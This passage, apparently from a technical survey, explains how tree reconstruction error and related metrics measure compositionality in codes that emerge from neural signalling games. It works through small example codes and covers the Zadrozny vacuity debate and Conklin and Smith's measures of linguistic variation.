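Andreas found that many of the low-scoring codes in the game experiment were trivial ones like this. *TexRel* (Perkins, 2021) repeated the experiment with images instead of lists of attributes. The images showed objects with nine possible colours and nine possible shapes, and the sender had to communicate a relation, such as one object being above another. Across 100 training runs, codes with a low tree reconstruction error also tended to have low precision. Precision is the fraction of pairs of cases with the same message that also have the same meaning, so it is 1 if every message has only one meaning.

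Low precision was common in Perkins's games. In one set of runs on the relations task, the agents judged 67% of images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Their precision was 0.03, so two cases with the same message almost always had different meanings. But cases with the same meaning got the same message 99% of the time. Codes that are this consistent but leave out most of the information can be easy to fit with a compositional model. Perkins suspects that a low tree reconstruction error may indicate low precision more than compositionality.

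Perkins suggests dividing the error by the precision. This penalizes codes that are nearly constant, but not a fully constant code. If the four objects come up equally often, the constant code has a precision of about 1/4, and 0 divided by 1/4 is still 0. It still scores better than the parity code, which has a precision of 1 and keeps its score of 1.0. Reporting the receiver's success rate or the precision next to the tree reconstruction error is safer, because readers can then see whether a code with a good score communicates anything.

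### Scores without a common scale

Tree reconstruction error is in the units of whatever distance the researcher chose, so a score of 3 may be good for one code and bad for another. Topographic similarity, by contrast, always lies between −1 and 1.

Message length affects the score. If the sender in the parity code writes every symbol twice, so that "ac" becomes "aacc", the score doubles from 1.0 to 2.0 even though the code is just as regular.

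Very different codes can also have the same score. A holistic code that gives each object its own one-symbol message, from a vocabulary of four symbols, scores 1.0 with addition and L1 distance, the same as the original parity code. This is the worst possible score for one-symbol messages, since a model whose vectors are all zero has an error of exactly 1 on each symbol. For two-symbol messages, the worst score is 2, and the parity code scores half that because one of its two positions is perfectly regular.

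Dividing by the length of the message would separate these two codes, but the score would still depend on the size of the world. In the four-object world, randomly assigning the four messages gives an average score of 0.67 out of 2, because four primitive vectors can fit four messages fairly well by chance. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, 50 vectors have to fit 625 messages, so a random code is much less likely to look regular.

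Vocabulary size also affects the error, especially with distances other than L1. Korbak and colleagues replace L1 distance with cross-entropy, which converts the model's numbers for each position into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct symbol. If a position is completely unpredictable and all symbols are equally common, its cross-entropy is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 0.69 for two symbols and 2.77 for 16.

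Changing the distance from L1 to cross-entropy can take the holistic code with one symbol per object from the worst possible score to a nearly perfect one. Suppose each object's symbol gets one point from the object's colour and one from its shape. The correct symbol then always has two points, and every other symbol has at most one. If we multiply all the points by a large number, the correct symbol's probability gets close to 1 and the cross-entropy gets close to 0. The parity code still gets 0.69 with cross-entropy.

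Published scores are hard to interpret for the same reasons. In Andreas's game, the code in which "jb" seemed to name the red square scores 2.96, and another code scores 4.30. Their messages have four symbols, so a model with only zero vectors would score 4. The search that produced the 4.30 therefore probably stopped before it found the best model.

One remedy is to compare each score with a baseline from the same system. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*, measured how well image networks' vectors decompose into attributes such as wing colour. They noticed that some vectors are easier to decompose than others, whatever the attributes. Their example is the variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images while its training pushes its vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution. They therefore divided the tree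 reconstruction error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones.

A ratio of 1 means that the real attributes explain the vectors no better than random ones. For photographs of birds, the ratios ranged from 0.62 to 1.12, depending on the network and its training. For photographs of animals, some variational autoencoders had ratios above 1.6. These ratios are easier to interpret than raw scores. They also make constant codes easy to detect, because a constant code has an error of 0 with any attributes, so its ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

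### The link to topographic similarity

Andreas also proves an inequality that connects the two measures. It uses tree edit distance Δ, the smallest total of edits needed to turn one derivation into another. Replacing a primitive counts as 1, and adding or removing part of a tree counts as the number of primitives in that part. For objects with a colour and a shape, Δ is the number of attributes on which they differ.

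Suppose that TRE(*x*) is at most ε for every input, and that three conditions hold:

1. The vectors of any two primitives are at most 1 apart.
2. Every primitive's vector is at most 1 away from the identity element, the representation that changes nothing when combined with another. For addition, this is the zero vector.
3. Combining parts does not amplify differences: δ(*p* * *q*, *r* * *s*) ≤ δ(*p*, *r*) + δ(*q*, *s*).

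Then, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

δ( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′) ) ≤ Δ( *D*(*x*), *D*(*x*′) ) + 2ε

To see why, we can go from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x*′) by way of the model. The distance from *f*(*x*) to the model's representation of *x* is at most ε, and so is the distance from the model's representation of *x*′ to *f*(*x*′). Between these two steps, we turn one derivation into the other. By the first condition, each replaced primitive moves the model's representation by at most 1, and the third condition ensures that this movement does not grow as we go up the tree. The second condition covers primitives that occur in only one of the trees.

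Adding up the steps requires the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance violates this and is undefined for the zero vector, so the result does not apply to the scores that Andreas computes for vectors inside networks. The result suits addition with L1 distance much better. With the linear form, the third condition can fail if *A* or *B* stretches distances.

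In the running example, the vectors for blue and red are 2 apart, so we have to halve the L1 distance to meet the first condition. The distance between two messages is then the number of positions in which they differ. For the compositional code, ε is 0, so two messages differ in at most as many positions as their objects differ in attributes. For the parity code, the model that hedges has an error of 0.5 for every object after halving. The inequality then allows a distance of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 between the messages for a blue circle and a blue square, which is their actual distance. But two-symbol messages can't be more than 2 apart, so with an error of 0.5 the inequality doesn't rule anything out.

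Even with an error of 0, the inequality does not guarantee a high topographic similarity. It prevents similar inputs from having very different representations, but very different inputs can still have similar or identical ones. Andreas gives the example of representing arithmetic expressions by their results. The expressions 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have no numbers in common, but both get the representation 6. This system is perfectly compositional because the result of a sum depends only on the results of its parts, but we can infer little about the distance between two expressions from the distance between their results.

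The same thing happens in signalling games. The constant code has an error of 0 and no topographic similarity score, and the code that names only the colour has an error of 0 and a topographic similarity of 0.5. The five-message code of Lazaridou and colleagues, which sorted objects perfectly by colour, had a topographic similarity of only 0.06, but a model with one vector for each colour and zero vectors for everything else would reproduce it without error.

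## Can any code be made to look compositional by choosing the composition rule?

Almost any code can be made to look compositional if the researcher may pick any composition function. Andreas proves in a remark that if every input has its own derivation, some composition function brings the tree reconstruction error to 0. The function in his proof is a list of cases. Given the vectors for "blue" and "circle", it returns the message the system sends for a blue circle, and it has a separate entry for every other input.

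For the parity code, four entries are enough:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| **blue** | ac | bd |
| **red** | bc | ad |

The vectors for the four primitives only have to differ from one another, so that the function can find the right row and column. The error is then 0, compared with 1.0 for the best model with addition. But the table is just a copy of the code. With other entries, it would fit any other code for these objects equally well, and a random code for 625 objects only needs a table with 625 entries.

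The parity code has a real rule, based on whether a sum is even or odd, but in a world of four objects this rule and the table are the same function. The difference only shows in larger worlds, such as the version with 31 values per attribute, where two short formulas cover all 961 objects and a table needs an entry for each. If the function is unrestricted, an error of 0 does not show whether a code has a short rule or only a long table.

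Andreas's result fails if the sender uses different messages for two pictures with the same derivation, such as blue circles in different places, because no function can return both messages for the same input. The result can also fail when the parts are themselves inputs, which Andreas does not mention. Suppose a sender uses the same message for a red circle and a red square when each appears alone, but different messages when each appears next to a blue star. The composition function would get the same two messages in both cases but would have to return different results.

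### An older dispute

Linguists and philosophers have long argued over whether the definition of compositionality excludes anything. Much of the argument concerns a theorem that Zadrozny published in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994). It starts from any set of expressions and any assignment of meanings *m*, however irregular. Zadrozny replaces each meaning with a function μ(*s*) such that, for any expressions *s* and *t*,

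μ(*s*.*t*) = μ(*s*)(μ(*t*)) and μ(*s*)(*s*) = *m*(*s*)

Here *s*.*t* is *s* followed by *t*. The first equation makes the new assignment compositional, because the new meanings of the parts determine the new meaning of the whole. The second lets us recover the original meanings.

One of Zadrozny's examples is "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. Zadrozny replaces the meaning of "high" with a list that has an entry for each word that can follow it. The entry for "wall" gives a high wall, and the entry for "seas" gives the open sea. This works like Andreas's table, except that each word's meaning contains its own row. Zadrozny concludes that the standard definition is "formally vacuous".

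Kazmi and Pelletier objected in 1998 that Zadrozny's lists are not meanings. According to Lappin and Zadrozny's *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Kazmi and Pelletier added that one could just as well let every expression stand for itself. That assignment is also compositional, and anyone who knows *m* can recover the original meanings from it. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that it returns only the words, whereas the lists contain the meanings.

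*On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (Westerståhl, 1998) explains why the construction always succeeds. To show that a language is not compositional, we need two expressions that have the same meaning but contribute differently to a larger expression. For example, "A man is walking in the park" is true in exactly the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but adding "He whistles" to each produces texts with different meanings. So if the language is compositional, meanings can't just be truth conditions. Groenendijk and Stokhof responded with a different theory of meaning, in which the two sentences differ in meaning.

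Zadrozny's construction also gives the two sentences different meanings, but only because their lists have different entries. An assignment in which no two expressions share a meaning is automatically compositional, because a counterexample would need two expressions with the same meaning. Westerståhl shows that the same effect can be achieved much more simply by replacing each meaning with a pair that consists of the expression and its original meaning. Westerståhl considers this version so obviously trivial that we can learn nothing about compositionality from it or from Zadrozny's theorem.

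Lappin and Zadrozny answer that this criticism adds to the definition the requirement that expressions with the same original meaning must also share a new meaning. If swapping two such expressions changes the meaning of some sentence, no compositional assignment can satisfy that requirement. They also prove that a version of the construction gives the same new meaning to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. The linguist Kracht accepts that proofs of this kind are correct, but argues that the notion of compositionality they use does not match our intuitions.

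Both sides accept that the bare definition excludes very little if we may change the meanings freely. Kharitonov and Baroni, writing about emergent codes, likewise call the standard definition "so general as to be vacuous for our purposes", because even their sum-and-difference code satisfies it. They therefore use naïve compositionality, which also restricts how the parts may combine.

Westerståhl's objection relies on intuitions about what expressions mean, but a signalling game provides no intuitions about what "blue" means by itself. The researcher can choose its vector freely, and so must restrict the composition function instead. Even when a language model supplies vectors for the parts, two different phrases will rarely have the same vector, so an unrestricted function could still fit almost any set of phrase vectors. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* therefore defines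 the error relative to a chosen set of functions.

Zadrozny proposes the same remedy and illustrates it with numerals. If we split 123 into 12 and 3, we can calculate its value as 10 × 12 + 3, and the same formula works for every numeral. If we split off the first digit instead, we have to multiply it by 100 in 123 but by 10 in 12. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of these two parts gives the right result for every numeral. But a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite list of ordinary numerals. A polynomial of degree 1 has only three coefficients, so three suitable numerals determine it, and we can test it on any others.

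### Addition, matrices and a neural network

Fitted composition functions raise the same issue. In an appendix to their test of seven metrics, Korbak and colleagues computed tree reconstruction error with addition, with the linear form *A*·*x* + *B*·*y*, and with a two-layer neural network:

*x* * *y* = *W*₂ tanh(*W*₁₁·*x* + *W*₁₂·*y* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Tanh maps each of 50 hidden values to a number between −1 and 1. The matrices *W* and vectors *b* are adjustable.

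Unlike the other two functions, the network gave a low error even for the holistic code and for a code with randomly drawn symbols. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model fits the individual messages instead of a pattern they share. Changing the learning rate or training length made no difference.

Having more parameters than data points, a common explanation for overfitting, can't fully explain why the network fits random codes. The linear model has even more parameters and doesn't fit them in this way. Suppose the alphabet has 50 letters, one for each colour and shape. Each message then becomes 100 numbers, and the vectors for the 50 primitives contain 5,000 parameters. The network adds 15,150, for a total of about 20,000, or 16 for each of the 1,250 symbols in the 625 messages. The linear model instead adds two matrices with 20,000 entries between them,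 for a total of 25,000.

We should instead count the adjustable values that help fit a single entry in the messages, such as the entry that records whether the first symbol is "k". In the linear form, blue contributes the same vector to every message about a blue object, so the prediction is still a colour term plus a shape term, and the matrices add no flexibility. One of the 25 colour terms and 25 shape terms is redundant, because raising all colour terms and lowering all shape terms by the same amount changes no prediction. That leaves 49 adjustable values for 625 data points, so a code has to meet 576 independent conditions for a perfect fit. The four-object world has three adjustable values for four data points, which leaves one condition, and the parity code violates it.

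These conditions don't apply to the network because tanh is not linear, so the effect of a colour can depend on the shape. Three hidden units are enough to reproduce the parity code exactly, two for the first symbol and one for the second. With 50 units, the network can fit many individual exceptions.

The network also did badly on one regular code, in which the message names the colour, the shape or both, depending on the context. A flexible function can miss a pattern if gradient descent doesn't find the right weights, so the network's scores can make a code look either more or less compositional than it is.

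*Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) uses a neural network for only part of the tree. For images such as a red square above a blue circle, a learned network computes a vector for each object, and the scene's vector is the average of the object vectors. The network could treat every kind of object as a special case, but it must give each object the same vector in every scene. A low error is therefore much stronger evidence about how scenes are built from objects than about how objects are built from colours and shapes.

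### Fixing the rule in advance

Andreas concludes that the researcher has to commit to a restricted composition function. Doing so before looking at the code prevents anyone from tailoring the function to it. In the four-object world, addition gives an error of 0 for only 8 of the 24 codes that use the four messages, while an unrestricted function gives an error of 0 for all 24.

A small world can still produce a good score by luck. A high error counts only against the chosen rule. For example, the parity code is perfectly systematic but has a high error when the rule is addition. Researchers can try several rules, but if they report only the lowest error, their commitment to a rule means much less. They can instead allow complex rules and penalize each one by the length of its description.

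### Predicting combinations left out of the fit

The researcher can also fit the model to some combinations and measure its error on others. A lookup table fails this test because it has no entries for the missing combinations. A neural network can make predictions for them, but the exceptions it memorized from the fitted combinations don't make those predictions more accurate.

Suppose we leave out the red square and fit the other three objects with addition. Every code fits perfectly, because the model has three adjustable values for three data points. The model predicts the message for the red square by adding the messages for the blue square and the red circle, then subtracting the message for the blue circle. For the compositional code, this gives "bd", which is correct. For the parity code, the second symbol is right, but the model predicts two "b"s minus one "a" for the first, which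 is actually "a". The error is 4, twice that of a model whose vectors are all zero.

*Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?* (2026) tests additive predictions by leaving out one combination at a time and by repeatedly leaving out groups of combinations. One of its measures avoids the problem of units by counting how often the true representation is among the nearest neighbours of the predicted one. When one combination is left out, the candidates are all the combinations, but when a group is left out, they are only the combinations in that group. A smaller set of candidates makes the task easier, so the two success rates are not comparable.

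This control requires every primitive to appear in the fitted data, since the model would otherwise have no vector for it. It also can't detect a constant code, because that code's messages are perfectly predictable.

### Shuffling the derivations

Another control keeps the messages but randomly reassigns the derivations, then refits the model with the same composition function and number of adjustable values. If the model fit the original data well only because it is flexible, it should fit the shuffled data about equally well.

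The table shows the tree reconstruction error for codes in the four-object world. The holistic code gives each object its own one-symbol message.

| Code | Lookup table | Addition | Addition, left-out object | Addition, shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Parity | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Holistic | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The compositional code has a lower error than its shuffled versions on average, but a third of the shuffled versions also have an error of 0. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the shuffled scores as well as their average. The parity code has a higher error than its shuffled versions on average, because shuffling sometimes turns it into a compositional code. So an error above the shuffled average doesn't show that a code has no rule.

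Sylvain and colleagues used a version of this control for image networks. They divided the error with the real attributes by the error with a random table of zeros and ones. On bird photographs, networks trained to classify species had ratios of 0.74 to 0.81, so the real attributes reduced the error by 19% to 26%. Variational autoencoders had ratios of 1.04 to 1.12. On photographs of scenes, the ratios were 0.79 to 0.85 for classifiers and 0.99 to 1.04 for variational autoencoders.

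The remaining error could still be large at a ratio of 0.75, and a ratio near 1 may be caused by the labels. Sylvain and colleagues note that the scene attributes are averages over whole classes, so an individual photograph may not show its class's attributes.

Dataset size also matters. The bird data have 312 attributes but only 150 training species. If all images of a species share the same attributes, real or random, addition has enough free vectors to fit almost any set of species averages. Comparing real and random attributes is then informative only for species left out of the fit.

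A random table also loses the pattern of which attributes tend to occur together, and this alone could move the ratio away from 1. Swapping whole attribute lists between species would keep that pattern and break only the link between the attributes and the images.

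## Which compositional codes do the measures fail to recognise?

A code that follows a clear rule sometimes scores like a random one. This is the opposite of the error caused by an overly flexible composition function, which makes random codes look regular. To find rule-based codes that the measures miss, researchers build codes by hand from known rules and then compute the scores.

### Two stricter measures

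These tests usually include two measures from Chaabouni and colleagues, who consider topographic similarity too vague about how the parts of a message combine. Positional disentanglement measures how far each message position carries information about only one attribute. It uses entropy and mutual information. The entropy *H* of a symbol is our uncertainty about it, in bits. The mutual information *I* between a symbol and an attribute is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other.

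For the symbol *s*ⱼ in position *j*, let *a*₁ be the attribute that shares the most information with it and *a*₂ the runner-up. For messages of length *L*,

posdis = (1/*L*) Σⱼ [ *I*(*s*ⱼ; *a*₁) − *I*(*s*ⱼ; *a*₂) ] / *H*(*s*ⱼ)

The average leaves out positions where the symbol never changes. In the compositional code for four objects, the first symbol gives one bit about colour and nothing about shape, and its entropy is one bit, so the first position scores 1, as does the second. In the parity code, the first symbol on its own gives no information about either attribute, so that position scores 0 and the code scores 0.5.

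Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order. It replaces the symbol in a position with *n*ᵥ, the number of times symbol *v* occurs anywhere in the message, and averages over the *V* symbols of the vocabulary:

bosdis = (1/*V*) Σᵥ [ *I*(*n*ᵥ; *a*₁) − *I*(*n*ᵥ; *a*₂) ] / *H*(*n*ᵥ)

Suppose a sender writes "ac" for a blue circle, "da" for a blue square, "cb" for a red circle and "bd" for a red square. In either position, "a" means blue, "b" red, "c" circle and "d" square, so bag-of-symbols disentanglement is 1. Positional disentanglement is 0 because each position has a different letter for every object and so reveals both attributes equally well.

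The reverse happens if the sender uses the same two letters for colours and shapes, as in "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". A letter's position now determines whether it refers to colour or shape, so positional disentanglement is 1. But a message with one "a" could mean a blue square or a red circle, and bag-of-symbols disentanglement is 0.

The measures also disagree on trained codes. Across all of Chaabouni and colleagues' successful runs, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement was only 0.08.

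### Blue circles and good cooks

Korbak and colleagues argue that most measures only look for the simplest kind of composition, which they call trivial. For example, "blue circle" applies to whatever is both blue and a circle, so its meaning is the intersection of two sets. In what they call non-trivial composition, the meaning of a phrase still depends on the meanings of its parts, but through a more complex function than intersection. A good cook, for instance, isn't simply a good person who cooks, and "good" means something else again in "good climber".

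This distinction only works if each symbol must stand for a property like "blue", and not for an arbitrary collection of objects. Without that requirement, even a holistic code is trivially compositional, because in any code with fixed-length messages, the set of objects that share a message is the intersection of the sets that match it in each position. In the parity code, for example, an "a" in first position covers the blue circle and the red square, a "c" in second position covers the circles, and only the blue circle belongs to both sets.

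### Nine codes and seven measures

Korbak and colleagues built nine codes for objects that come in 25 colours and 25 shapes. One code was trivially compositional, and two were controls, one holistic and one with randomly drawn letters. They intended the other six as minimal models of non-trivial composition. Three of these six assign numbers to the colours and shapes and do arithmetic with them.

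| Code | How it builds a message | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive | The same letters name colours and shapes, depending on position | blue square "dd", blue circle "da" |
| Negation | There are only two shapes, and a circle is "not a box" | blue box "ax", blue circle "a!x" |
| Context-sensitive | The message names the colour, the shape or both, as the situation requires | blue square "e", "c" or "ec" |
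| Rotated | One letter for the difference of the two numbers, one for their sum | blue square "di", green circle "dh" |
| Entangled | The same, but with modular arithmetic | blue square "ii", green circle "if" |
| Diagonal | One letter for the sum, one for the object's place among those with that sum | blue circle "jj", green square "jd" |

They applied topographic similarity, both kinds of disentanglement, tree reconstruction error with the linear form, and three other measures. Context independence finds the symbol that best indicates each attribute value and measures how reliably the two predict each other. Conflict count assumes one position per attribute and counts how often a symbol departs from its usual meaning. The third measure was the accuracy of a newly trained receiver on objects not used in its training.

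Nearly all the measures separated the trivially compositional code from the two controls. But topographic similarity, both kinds of disentanglement, context independence and conflict count recognised only the simplest of the other codes, such as negation and order-sensitivity. Only tree reconstruction error gave all six a good score.

### Why sums fit an additive model

The result for the rotated code is surprising, since each of its letters depends on both attributes. It arises because Korbak and colleagues chose cross-entropy as the distance, which lets the error get close to 0 as long as the right symbol always has the most points. Both addition and the linear form give each symbol some points for the colour and some for the shape.

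Let *i* be the number of the colour and *j* the number of the shape, so that the right symbol is *k* = *i* + *j*. Suppose symbol *k* gets −(*k* − *i* − *j*)² points. This is 0 for the right symbol and negative for all others. Multiplying it out gives

−(*k* − *i* − *j*)² = (2*ki* − *k*²/2) + (2*kj* − *k*²/2) − (*i* + *j*)²

The first bracket depends only on the symbol and the colour, so it can go into the colour's vector. The second can go into the shape's vector. The last term depends on colour and shape together, but we can drop it because adding the same number to every symbol's points does not change the probabilities. For colour 1 and shape 2, symbols 2, 3 and 4 get 8, 9 and 8 points, so the correct symbol, 3, has the most. The difference works the same way with −*j* in place of *j*.

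The diagonal code needs a different construction. Its second letter encodes the smaller of *j* and *n* − *i*, where *n* is the highest colour number. The colour can add a heavy penalty to every symbol above *n* − *i*, and the shape can add one to every symbol above *j*. The correct symbol is then the highest one without a penalty, and it gets the highest score if higher symbols otherwise score slightly more than lower ones.

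None of this works with L1 distance, because the model has to match the exact numbers in the message. The next table compares the two versions in the four-object world, using addition. It lists the messages for the blue circle, blue square, red circle and red square, in that order. In the sum-and-difference code, blue and circle count as 0 and red and square as 1.

| Code | Messages | Topographic similarity | Posdis | Bosdis | TRE, L1 | TRE, cross-entropy |
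|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | ac, ad, bc, bd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared letters | aa, ab, ba, bb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free order | ac, da, cb, bd | undefined | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sum and difference | ad, be, ce, af | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Parity | ac, bd, bc, ad | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

The zeros in the last column are limits that the model approaches as the points grow. The sum-and-difference code has the lowest possible topographic similarity, because objects that differ in one attribute differ in both letters, while objects that differ in both attributes share a letter. Its L1 error of 2.0 is also the worst possible for two-symbol messages. So tree reconstruction error succeeds in this test as much because it uses cross-entropy as because it fits a compositional model.

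The free-order code scores zero for a worse reason, which is that each position has a different letter for every object. Cross-entropy gives the same score to a holistic code with one symbol per object. Korbak and colleagues' test did not reveal this flaw because the letters in their holistic and random codes recur in many messages.

### Sums that wrap around

The entangled code is modelled on Kharitonov and Baroni's code for 31 values, which uses arithmetic modulo 31, so the count returns to the first symbol after the last. No assignment of points can represent this.

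To see why, suppose there are *n* colours, *n* shapes and *n* symbols, and the right symbol for colour *i* and shape *j* is *i* + *j* modulo *n*. For any fixed colour, each symbol is right for exactly one shape. So if we add up the points that the colours give to the right symbols over all *n*² objects, we count every combination of colour and symbol exactly once. The same is true of the points from the shapes. It is also true if we replace each right symbol with the one after it, so the two totals are equal. The right symbol therefore can't have more points than the next symbol for every object.

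The argument holds for a shift of any size, so on average the right symbol gets no more points than the others. The cross-entropy therefore cannot fall below the natural logarithm of *n*, its value for a completely unpredictable position. For 25 values, this minimum is 3.2 per symbol.

Yet the entangled code got a good score, and the examples that Korbak and colleagues print may explain why. For five colours and five shapes, they calculate modulo 10. The sums only go up to 8 and the nine possible differences all stay distinct, so the entangled code is just the rotated code with different letters. Their code for 25 values presumably had a similarly large modulus, since the error could not have been low with a modulus of 25. Their finding thus covers five kinds of code at most and does not extend to Kharitonov and Baroni's original.

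It is debatable whether a code that wraps around should count as compositional. Its rule is very short, but neither symbol alone gives any information about either attribute. Without the wrapping, a single symbol gives some information, because a sum of 0 identifies the object and a sum of 1 leaves only two candidates.

*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* tested how well receivers learn a "mutation" language, in which every attribute value has its own string of characters and the message is the sum of these strings, character by character, modulo the size of the alphabet. The topographic similarity was 0.000, and receivers had not reached 99% accuracy after 100 passes through the data. Random messages gave the same results. When the strings overlapped only partly, the similarity was 0.36 and receivers needed about 25 passes to reach that accuracy,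 compared with about five for a language that concatenated the strings.

The study concludes that this kind of compositionality may not matter in practice, but its receivers were small recurrent networks, and another architecture might find the rule. Still, a low score for such a code is fair if the question is whether the message has usable parts, and misleading only if we take it to mean that the code has no rule.

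### Synonyms and free word order

Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith object to the usual measures on different grounds, in a study that Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, reprints. They point to four kinds of variation that are common in human languages:

- Synonymy: "loves" and "adores" mean nearly the same.
- Homonymy: "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river.
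- Word-order freedom: Basque allows both "Ollie Ernest ikusi zuen" and "Ollie ikusi zuen Ernest" for "Ollie saw Ernest".
- Entanglement: "went" expresses an action and a tense in one piece.

All of this lowers the scores, because it makes similar meanings look less similar in form or makes symbols less tied to a single meaning, even though speakers can still combine words into new sentences.

Suppose a perfectly regular two-symbol code for 25 colours and 25 shapes is changed so that every colour and shape has two interchangeable symbols, each used for about half of the objects with that colour or shape. Topographic similarity falls from 1 to about 0.68, and positional disentanglement falls from 1 to about 0.65. Tree reconstruction error with L1 distance rises from 0 to about 1.9, where 2 is the worst possible score. With cross-entropy, the error can stay near 0, but only because the model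 can memorize which synonym each object gets. The vector for a shape includes a score for each colour symbol, so the vector for "circle" can raise the score of one word for blue while the vector for "square" raises the score of the other.

Conklin and Smith measure the variation directly. They start from the probability of each character in each position, given one part of the meaning, such as "Ollie" as the subject. The entropy in first position is 0 if Ollie always gets an "A" there, and highest if every character is equally likely. All four measures run from 0 for a perfectly regular code to 1 for maximum variation.

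For synonymy, they take the position where the entropy is lowest, divide by the maximum, and average over all parts of meaning:

synonymy = average of minₚ *H*(character in position *p* | part of meaning) / log(number of characters)

Homonymy uses the reverse, the entropy of the meaning given the character. Word-order freedom first averages the entropies in each position over everything that can fill a role, such as all possible subjects, and only then takes the lowest average. The result is low if all subjects appear in the same place. Entanglement compares these averages for two roles and is high if the roles affect the same positions.

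Conklin and Smith trained 20 pairs of networks in each of three sizes, and also scored a perfectly regular code and a random one. The sender described sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, each with 25 options, which gives 15,625 sentences. Messages had up to six characters from an alphabet of 26.

| Code | Synonymy | Homonymy | Word-order freedom | Entanglement | Topographic similarity | Posdis |
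|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly regular | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Small networks | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Medium networks | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Large networks | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Networks of all three sizes communicated about 98% of ordinary held-out sentences correctly. On a harder set, chosen to differ as much as possible from the training sentences, they averaged 73%, 82% and 81%. Larger networks developed more variable codes, but network size had no significant correlation with accuracy on the harder set. Conklin and Smith conclude that topographic similarity and positional disentanglement measure how regular a code is, and that a code can be compositional without being very regular.

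The best example is the small-network run with the freest word order. A plot of its messages shows that verbs tend to come at the start, subjects in the middle and objects at the end. Yet its topographic similarity was 0.28 and its positional disentanglement 0.26, which most researchers would read as little structure.

The four measures are less good at telling the kinds of variation apart. The free-order code from the table of small codes has no synonyms, yet its synonymy score is 0.5, because "blue" can put either of two letters in each position. The synonymy score is close to being the same measure as the score for word-order freedom. Both use the same entropies and differ only in the order of averaging and taking the minimum, so the synonymy score can never exceed the other. In the experiment, the average scores for each network size were at most 0.03 apart.

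*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) used three of these measures to compare codes from people and from a large language model, Llama 3 70B. The players first learned random labels for 15 pictures and then communicated in pairs. There were 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs. The models reused labels for different pictures more often and settled on a more fixed word order, while people introduced more synonyms. Topographic similarity does not show these differences, but it predicted how well the players understood each other, which homonymy, synonymy and word-order freedom did not.

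Some human players showed number by repetition, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues consider this arguably not compositional, because it would not extend to large numbers. It is still clearly a rule, and edit distance penalizes it because going from one shape to two changes a single attribute but adds four letters.

A code can score well even when senders are free to vary their messages. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained each new sender to make the previous receiver draw the right picture, using any message that worked. They also rewarded senders for making their messages as different from one another as possible. The resulting codes still had higher topographic similarity than those from earlier methods.

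### Fused endings

Entanglement is the easiest of the four to build into an existing measure. The Spanish verb ending "-amos" expresses first person, plural and present tense in one piece, and no part of it means "plural". Linguists call this fusion. The study of inflectional morphology adapts topographic similarity to fusion by treating two attributes as one. If person and tense are fused, two verbs are the same distance apart on the combined attribute whether they differ in person, tense or both.

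The study recomputes topographic similarity with each pair of attributes fused in turn, takes the highest score, and subtracts the ordinary score from it. A positive difference means that the code looks more regular when those two attributes are treated as one. This requires at least three attributes, because fusing the only two would leave every pair of objects at the same distance.

The difference works as intended on hand-built languages. A language that concatenated a separate string for each attribute value had a topographic similarity of 0.63, and fusing two attributes lowered it by 0.24. A language with fused attributes had an ordinary topographic similarity of only 0.24, but fusing the right pair raised it by 0.18.

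For the trained agents, the study modelled the attributes on those of verbs. One attribute had 42 values, like a verb's root, and the others had two or three, like tense and person. Messages had nine characters from an alphabet of eight, so most values needed several characters. (Finding these multi-character pieces is a separate problem called morpheme induction.) Fusion lowered the score by 0.04 on average when there were three attributes of 16 values each, but raised it by 0.04, from an average of 0.09, when there was one root attribute and three two-valued ones.

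In six of eight codes for three attributes with 42, two and three values, the best pair to fuse was the two attributes with the fewest values. Human languages also fuse tense with person far more often than they fuse either with the root. This may be because fusing tense with person adds few symbols. Two tenses and three persons need five symbols when separate and six when fused, while 42 roots and three persons need 45 when separate and 126 when fused.

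The study also computed ordinary topographic similarity for 50 samples each of Spanish and Arabic verb forms. Nearly all the trained codes with the same attribute sizes scored lower. Arabic puts its grammatical vowels inside the root, and both languages fuse endings, so these kinds of variation alone don't lower a code's score to the level that trained agents typically reach. The comparison doesn't test the effect of synonyms or word order, which tables of verb forms do not contain.

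### How much variation is too much?

Each kind of variation seems harmless in a human language, but a code with the maximum of all four is random. Conklin and Smith accept that a code in which every role affects every position would not be compositional. Their large networks reached an entanglement of 0.80, but the measure, which runs from 0 to 1, has no threshold at which a code stops being compositional.

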